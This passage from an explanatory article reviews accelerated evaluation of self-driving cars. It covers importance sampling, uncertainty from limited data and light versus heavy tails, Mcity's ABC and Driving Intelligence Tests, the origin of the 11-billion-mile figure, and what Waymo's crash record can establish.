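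A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. While the system stays within its physical limits, the gap at any moment follows a normal distribution whose spread is proportional to σ. A probability of one in 10 million corresponds to a gap about 5.2 standard deviations below the mean. If σ is 10% larger, the same gap is only 4.7 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability rises about elevenfold. If σ is 10% smaller, the probability falls by a factor of about 27. On this approximation, an error of less than 1% in σ would change the crash rate by 20%, the same as the relative half-width the simulations were run to achieve.

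The amount of data is unlikely to be the main source of error in σ. The recordings contain at least 27 million steps of 0.3 seconds, enough to estimate σ to within a few hundredths of a percent if the steps were independent. But they come from about 100 drivers around Ann Arbor, and Zhao accepted that people elsewhere may drive differently. Smoothing the accelerations also affects σ, because it removes measurement error but flattens sudden braking. The researchers then used a fitting method that gives outliers less influence, although here the outliers may be the dangerous moments.

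The normal curve is a bigger concern because it makes hard braking too rare. In the fitted model, the lead car's acceleration has a long-run standard deviation of about 0.75 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² is eight standard deviations from the mean and would happen about once in millions of years of continuous driving. Real drivers brake that hard in emergencies, but the model almost entirely leaves out such braking, so its simulated crashes come mostly from a chance build-up of smaller changes.

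### Adding the uncertainty from limited data

Members of the group later developed a way to include some of this uncertainty in the result. In *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) separate the error in an estimated crash rate into two parts. Simulation uncertainty comes from running a limited number of simulations, and accelerated evaluation reduces it. Input uncertainty comes from fitting the traffic model to limited data, so running more simulations doesn't reduce it.

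Their method starts with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again. The tester draws a new dataset at random from the original one or from the fitted traffic model, refits the model, and repeats this hundreds of times. Each refitted model gives a different crash rate, and the spread of these rates gives a confidence interval.

Running a fresh set of simulations for every refitted model would be expensive. Huang and colleagues instead reuse the original runs and multiply each result by another likelihood ratio:

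p(x | θᵢ) / p(x | θ̂)

Here θ̂ stands for the original parameters of the traffic model and θᵢ for the refitted ones. The vehicle responds to a given scenario x in the same way under both, and only the probability of x changes, so the method requires no additional tests. The ratios can become very large if the parameters are highly uncertain, but Huang and colleagues regard this as a warning that the traffic model itself is unreliable.

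They first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5. This is about 2.9 in 10 million, not far from the crash probability in the car-following study. They estimated the mean and standard deviation from simulated data, calculated 95% confidence intervals and repeated the process 10,000 times. Intervals that ignored input uncertainty contained the true answer only 1.8% of the time with 100 data points and 19% of the time with 10,000. Intervals that included it contained the answer about 94% of the time with 100 data points and 95% with 10,000. However, these intervals were much wider, and with 100 data points their average width was more than 40 times the probability itself.

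Huang and colleagues then applied the method to cut-ins, using 12,304 recorded lane changes at about 30 m/s and 100,000 accelerated simulations. Including input uncertainty raised the upper limit on the crash rate to roughly 1.5 times its original value, so judging the vehicle by the original limit would underestimate the risk.

Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to car-following, where the bootstrap might understate the uncertainty. If it treated millions of time steps as independent, it would find almost no uncertainty in σ. Resampling whole drivers would be more realistic, since steps recorded from one person are likely to resemble each other. The method also assumes that the traffic model uses the right type of distribution and that only its parameters are uncertain, so it can't show whether a normal distribution is the wrong choice for braking. Huang and colleagues left methods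 without this assumption for future work.

Two of them later studied the tail again in a more general setting. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study the probability that a sum of independent random values becomes very large, and ask what happens if the model leaves out the most extreme values. With light tails, such as a normal or exponential curve's, a large total usually comes from many values that are each slightly high, so leaving out the far tail changes the estimated probability little. With heavy tails, such as a Pareto curve's, a large total usually comes from one huge value, and a model that cuts off such values too early can miss nearly all of the probability.

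Their theorems are not about cars, but the gap in the car-following model is also a weighted sum of many noise values. If sudden braking has a heavy tail in real traffic, a single hard stop could be the usual cause of a crash, and a model with normally distributed noise would miss it. The bootstrap may not reveal the problem, because in their experiments with heavy tails it greatly understated the uncertainty, even when the number of data points approached the inverse of the target probability. Fitting the tail separately with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest observations, helped somewhat but could add its own bias. Estimating how heavy the tail is would be more useful to a tester, because it could identify the cases that need more data.

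Another response is to calibrate the model against crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that ordinary car-following and lane-changing models cannot produce realistic dangerous events because their designers built them for crash-free driving. Its simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. Liu and colleagues adjust the rates of different human errors until the simulated mix of crash types matches that of Michigan crashes from 2016 to 2021. They assume that crashes increase in proportion to each error rate, which is only approximately true for small changes, so they limit each adjustment to a factor of two and repeat the process. Zhao's car-following study did not make this comparison with recorded crashes.

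## What did Mcity and later researchers do with the method?

Mcity, a partnership between the University of Michigan, the state's transport department and private companies, brought accelerated evaluation to a wider audience. Its test track in Ann Arbor, which has intersections, roundabouts and a stretch of city street, opened in July 2015, according to Liu's *Safety Assessment for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2023). Peng directed Mcity when it began promoting the method, and Henry Liu, another Michigan engineering professor, later succeeded him.

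In the Mcity white paper *From the Lab to the Street* (May 2017), Zhao and Peng claim that accelerated evaluation cuts testing by a factor of 300 to 100,000, so 1,000 test miles are equivalent to between 300,000 and 100 million ordinary miles. They say it can reduce testing time and cost by up to 99.9%.

Both ends of the range match the simulated car-following study, where the speed-up was 328 for conflicts and 112,000 for crashes. No physical car drove those miles, and it would have been unsafe to try because the accelerated runs steer the test vehicle towards a collision. The larger figure also depends on knowing the vehicle's control equations, but Zhao and Peng write in the same paper that manufacturers can't disclose such details, leaving testers with a "secretive black box".

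Some of the arithmetic is also loose. A saving of 99.9% corresponds to a factor of 1,000, while a factor of 300 saves 99.7% and a factor of 100,000 saves 99.999%. Zhao and Peng also estimate that a test car in city traffic covers at most 200 miles per eight-hour shift, and that driving around the clock would reach 100 million miles in a little over nine years. But three such shifts a day add up to 600 miles, or about 2 million miles in nine years, which is the figure given in Mcity's *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017). At that rate, reaching 100 million miles would take more than 450 years.

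### Where do the 11 billion miles come from?

Zhao and Peng write that consumers will want proof, with 80% confidence, that automated vehicles are 90% safer than human drivers, and that this would take 11 billion miles of driving. They give no source for the distance. The same number appears, with different conditions attached, in a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculate the distance needed to show that an automated vehicle has a lower fatality rate than human drivers:

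n = λ_A × ((z₁ + z₂)/(λ_H − λ_A))²

Here λ_H is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and λ_A is the automated vehicle's rate, which they assume is 20% lower. The value z₁ is 1.645, for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842, for 80% power (the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real). The result is 11.3 billion miles. Zhao and Peng may have mistaken the 80% power for 80% confidence, but their 90% improvement does not fit this calculation.

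A 90% improvement is much easier to detect than a 20% one. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for driving without failures, a vehicle would have to drive about 148 million miles without a death to show with 80% confidence that it is safer than human drivers, and about 1.5 billion to show that it is at least 90% safer. These are minimums, since a single death would lengthen the test, but both are far below 11 billion miles.

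The first formula would not work for such a large improvement because it uses a normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when they expect more than 30 failures. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model, along with those of Mobileye and Volvo, for using that approximation when crash numbers are low. This problem does not affect the 11-billion-mile result, because the vehicle would have about 99 fatalities over that distance.

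### The ABC Test

In March 2018 an Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and five days later a driver died in California while using Tesla's Autopilot. Mcity then proposed an independent test that automated vehicles would take before going on public roads. In *Mcity ABC Test*, Peng (2019) divides the test into accelerated evaluation, behaviour competence and corner cases.

The accelerated part covers car-following, lane changes and left turns, which account for seven of the ten most important types of vehicle-to-vehicle collision on a federal list. Peng cites Zhao's dissertation and lane-change paper as its basis. For behaviour competence, Mcity compiled 50 scenarios that a vehicle should handle safely, such as roundabouts, school buses and faded lane markings. It chose 35 to work on first, 16 of which suit slow shuttles on fixed routes. Corner cases test a vehicle at its limits,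 for example by checking whether a car that relies on cameras can recognise a black car on a dark night.

Peng wanted to run the whole test on a track rather than in simulation, because developers use incompatible software and guard it closely. He also wanted the exact speeds and distances to vary at random, so that manufacturers could not tune their vehicles to known cases. To keep the test fair, every vehicle would face the same number of cases at each level of difficulty.

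Peng (2020), in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, explains how to turn recorded traffic into track tests. The tester first fits a model of how people cut in, turn left or cross the road, then calculates how hard the test vehicle would have to brake in each case. Peng based the thresholds for difficulty on data from 107 drivers, who braked at less than 0.23g in 99% of their decelerations, less than 0.41g in 99.9% and less than 0.65g in 99.99%. A case is easy if the vehicle can avoid a crash by reacting within 0.6 seconds and braking at 0.23g. The tester leaves out impossible cases, in which the vehicle would crash even if it reacted within 0.2 seconds and braked at 0.65g.

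The tester draws cases from the remaining levels and stages them with a second car or a dummy pedestrian on a moving platform. Precise satellite positioning and a radio link between the cars allow the second car to arrive at the right time and speed. Peng proposed grading safety as pass or fail and giving a separate star rating for "roadmanship", or driving as other people expect. In 2,000 recorded left turns, drivers always refused gaps shorter than 3 seconds and accepted those longer than 7.5 seconds, so a car that waits for a 10-second gap would get a lower star rating.

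This procedure uses the traffic models from accelerated evaluation but not the reweighting, so the score is not a crash rate. A tester could recover a rate by weighting each level of difficulty by how often it occurs in ordinary traffic, but a track allows too few runs for that. The example in the 2019 paper has 30 cases of cutting in, while the Michigan simulations needed 57,700 to estimate the crash rate. If a vehicle passes 30 randomly chosen cases, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that it would fail fewer than about 10% of cases of that kind.

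Mcity first demonstrated the test remotely in June 2021 to industry representatives and policymakers. The demonstration covered seven of the 50 behaviour competence scenarios, including a highway merge, an opening car door and a deer beyond a blind curve, according to the University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity's test concept for highly automated vehicles*. In the pedestrian scenario, the vehicle came close to the pedestrian without hitting them. Peng used this example to argue that a vehicle can drive badly even if it avoids a crash, since hard braking may endanger the car behind.

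### What Mcity's current tests keep

Mcity's test programme now has two parts. The Driver Licensing Test runs a vehicle through set scenarios, and the Driving Intelligence Test places it in continuous traffic to estimate how often it crashes. Corner cases are no longer a separate part.

The version of the licensing test that Liu and colleagues describe has 14 scenarios, chosen with the help of Peng's 2019 library, and sorts cases into five levels of difficulty much like those of 2020. It now divides the range of speeds and distances into cells and tests the centre of each one, instead of picking cases at random. The random element is now in the Driving Intelligence Test, where the surrounding traffic behaves differently on every lap.

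The intelligence test also uses importance sampling, which the ABC Test had planned for its accelerated part. The intelligence test's link to Zhao is less direct. Liu and colleagues cite Peng's white paper and thank "the late Prof. Huei Peng" for discussions, but they don't cite Zhao's papers. Their sampling follows Feng, Yan and colleagues' *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), which Liu co-wrote. Importance sampling long predates both groups, so their shared use of it isn't evidence that the test derives from Zhao's work.

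### Many vehicles and many time steps

In Zhao's studies one other car affected the test vehicle. In city traffic, dozens of vehicles choose a manoeuvre at every time step, and the weight of a whole run is the product of all their likelihood ratios:

W = ∏ P(u(k) | s(k)) / q(u(k) | s(k))

Here s(k) is the state of the traffic at step k and u(k) is what the other vehicles do. P is their ordinary behaviour and q is the altered behaviour. Suppose a run contains 1,000 separate choices and the tester alters all of them slightly, so that the average squared ratio for each is 1.1. The average squared weight for the run is then 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, which makes the estimate useless. Zhao's uniform noise failed in the car-following study for the same reason.

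Feng and colleagues found that they could alter very few of the choices and still make crashes much more common. If the tester alters five choices instead of 1,000, the average squared weight in the example falls to 1.6. The other vehicles drive normally, so their ratios equal 1 and don't affect the weight.

To find the few choices worth altering, the test gives each possible manoeuvre a score:

V = P(manoeuvre) × P(crash | manoeuvre)

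The first factor is how often a human driver would make the manoeuvre in the current situation, and the second is the chance that it leads to a crash with the test vehicle. The software adds up each nearby vehicle's scores and selects the vehicle with the highest total. If every total is zero, it changes nothing. Otherwise it raises the probability of the selected vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres. The current Mcity test multiplies this probability by 3,000, up to a maximum of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. A fatal misjudgement that normally has a one-in-a-million probability would then happen three times in a thousand, and the usual weights correct for the increase.

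In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Liu and others used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error, to teach the surrounding vehicles when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which manoeuvre to choose. This is hard because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and the software learns nothing from it, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They tested a real automated vehicle on physical tracks among simulated traffic and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

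Liu and colleagues have since applied the Driving Intelligence Test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated version of the Mcity track. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. The system also failed eight of the 14 scenarios in the licensing test.

This vehicle hardly needs accelerated evaluation because it crashes about once every 330 miles. A direct count would reach the Michigan standard's 41 crashes in about 13,600 miles of simulation, compared with about 14 million miles for a vehicle as safe as a human driver. The experiment shows that the test can run on a complete driving system, but it is weak evidence of how much the method reduces the simulation needed.

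The estimate also excludes crashes caused by perception errors, because the researchers gave the system the true positions of other road users. They also left out laps on which the vehicle got stuck. One fault that made it get stuck appeared only when the vehicle and a car entering a roundabout were in a particular position relative to each other. This was among the most useful findings, and Autoware's developers fixed the fault.

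On the physical track, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving in two scenarios from the licensing test. It passed all ten cases, five per scenario. They also tested a Lincoln running Autoware among virtual cars. In one run, the Lincoln had a green light and braked for a virtual car that ran the red, but still hit it.

### When a failure goes unnoticed

The Mcity test scores manoeuvres with a model of human driving. If the real vehicle fails in a situation that a human would handle, the test may score that situation close to zero and so not make it more common. The estimate is still correct on average, but the failure may not appear in any practical number of runs.

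Zhao, who had moved to Carnegie Mellon University, took up this problem with Lam, Mansur Arief and others. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) show how it can mislead a tester. Suppose a crash happens when a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −4, and the tester knows only about the crashes above 4. Sampling from a normal distribution centred on 4 finds those crashes easily but produces a value below −4 less than once in a quadrillion draws. The estimate therefore settles at half the true probability, with a narrow confidence interval and no sign of the error.

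Their solution is to estimate an upper limit on the crash probability instead of the probability itself. It has two stages:

1. The tester runs some simulations with an existing method, such as the cross-entropy search, and records which scenarios end in a crash. A neural network learns to separate dangerous scenarios from safe ones. The tester then adjusts its threshold until it calls a scenario safe only if the simulations have already shown that a scenario at least as extreme is safe. Everything else counts as dangerous.
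2. An optimisation program finds the most probable point in each part of the dangerous region. The tester samples from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point, and uses the usual weights to estimate the probability of the whole region.

The region includes every real crash and some false alarms, so its probability is at least as high as the true crash probability. The second stage uses the neural network to classify each scenario as dangerous or not, instead of running the vehicle again.

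The tester chooses a fraction ε and a probability δ, and the chance that the estimate falls below the true probability by more than the fraction ε is guaranteed to be at most δ. The number of simulations needed grows slowly as crashes become rarer. A poor neural network makes the estimate too high, but the guarantee still holds.

This depends on a condition that Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity: if a scenario causes a crash, any scenario at least as extreme in every variable must cause one too. Software can break this rule. A car might brake for a vehicle that cuts in sharply but misjudge one that drifts across slowly, and the method would then wrongly treat the slow drift as safe because the sharp cut-in was. The proof also assumes that the traffic variables follow normal distributions, though Arief and colleagues expect it to extend to mixtures of normal distributions and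 other light-tailed distributions. As with Zhao's earlier work, the guarantee holds for the traffic model but does not show that the model matches real traffic.

Arief and colleagues first tried a two-variable problem with a known answer, using 30,000 samples. A cross-entropy search with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Their new limits always contained the true value. The cross-entropy method also did well with a mixture of two normal distributions, so its earlier failure came from a poor choice of distribution family.

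They then simulated an automated car behind a human driver who changes acceleration 15 times in a minute. The new method took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. They estimate that crude Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. The true probability is unknown, so the test cannot show how close the limits are to it. They describe the example as only close to monotonic, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it.

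The name, shared authors and citations tie this work directly to Zhao's. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) develop the theory at greater length in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) cites both Zhao's lane-change paper and Feng's 2021 work, so the two lines of research are at least partly connected.

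### Regulators and companies

Some companies have used Mcity's tests. *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (University of Michigan, 2023) reports that in November 2023 researchers began several months of testing on a May Mobility shuttle identical to those planned for Detroit. They planned to run both parts of the programme. An opinion article in The Hill says Mcity has put a range of commercial systems through the licensing test and found faults that required software changes. This is evidence of demand for the scenario tests, but not for crash rates estimated by importance sampling. Bosch helped to fund two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, but that is not the same as using their method on a product.

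No regulator is known to require such an estimate. The federal government relies on companies to certify their own vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, which reports a call for a national driving test. Researchers still cite the *Nature* paper. For example, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) cites it, but aims to make driving software more robust rather than to estimate a crash rate.

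### What Waymo's road record can settle

Since Zhao's dissertation, Waymo has driven far enough to estimate its crash rate by counting crashes directly. It has published crash data on well over 100 million driverless miles and reports fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that about 96 million miles are enough to detect a 25% reduction in injuries with 95% confidence and 80% power, and larger reductions take fewer miles. Waymo has therefore driven far enough to distinguish a substantial reduction from chance. The comparison with human drivers is still open to doubt because Waymo made it itself and because it depends on finding drivers who face similar roads and traffic.

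Fatality rates are harder to judge. Human drivers nationally have about one death every 92 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an automated vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

The record also covers vehicles that Waymo has already released, on roads that Waymo chose. It averages over many versions of the software, so it provides little evidence about a new update and none about another company's first car. A developer who wants the same kind of evidence for a new vehicle has to drive it on public roads first. Even if that vehicle never injured anyone, it would have to drive 3.9 million miles among the public before the developer could show with 95% confidence that it injures people no more often than human drivers do.
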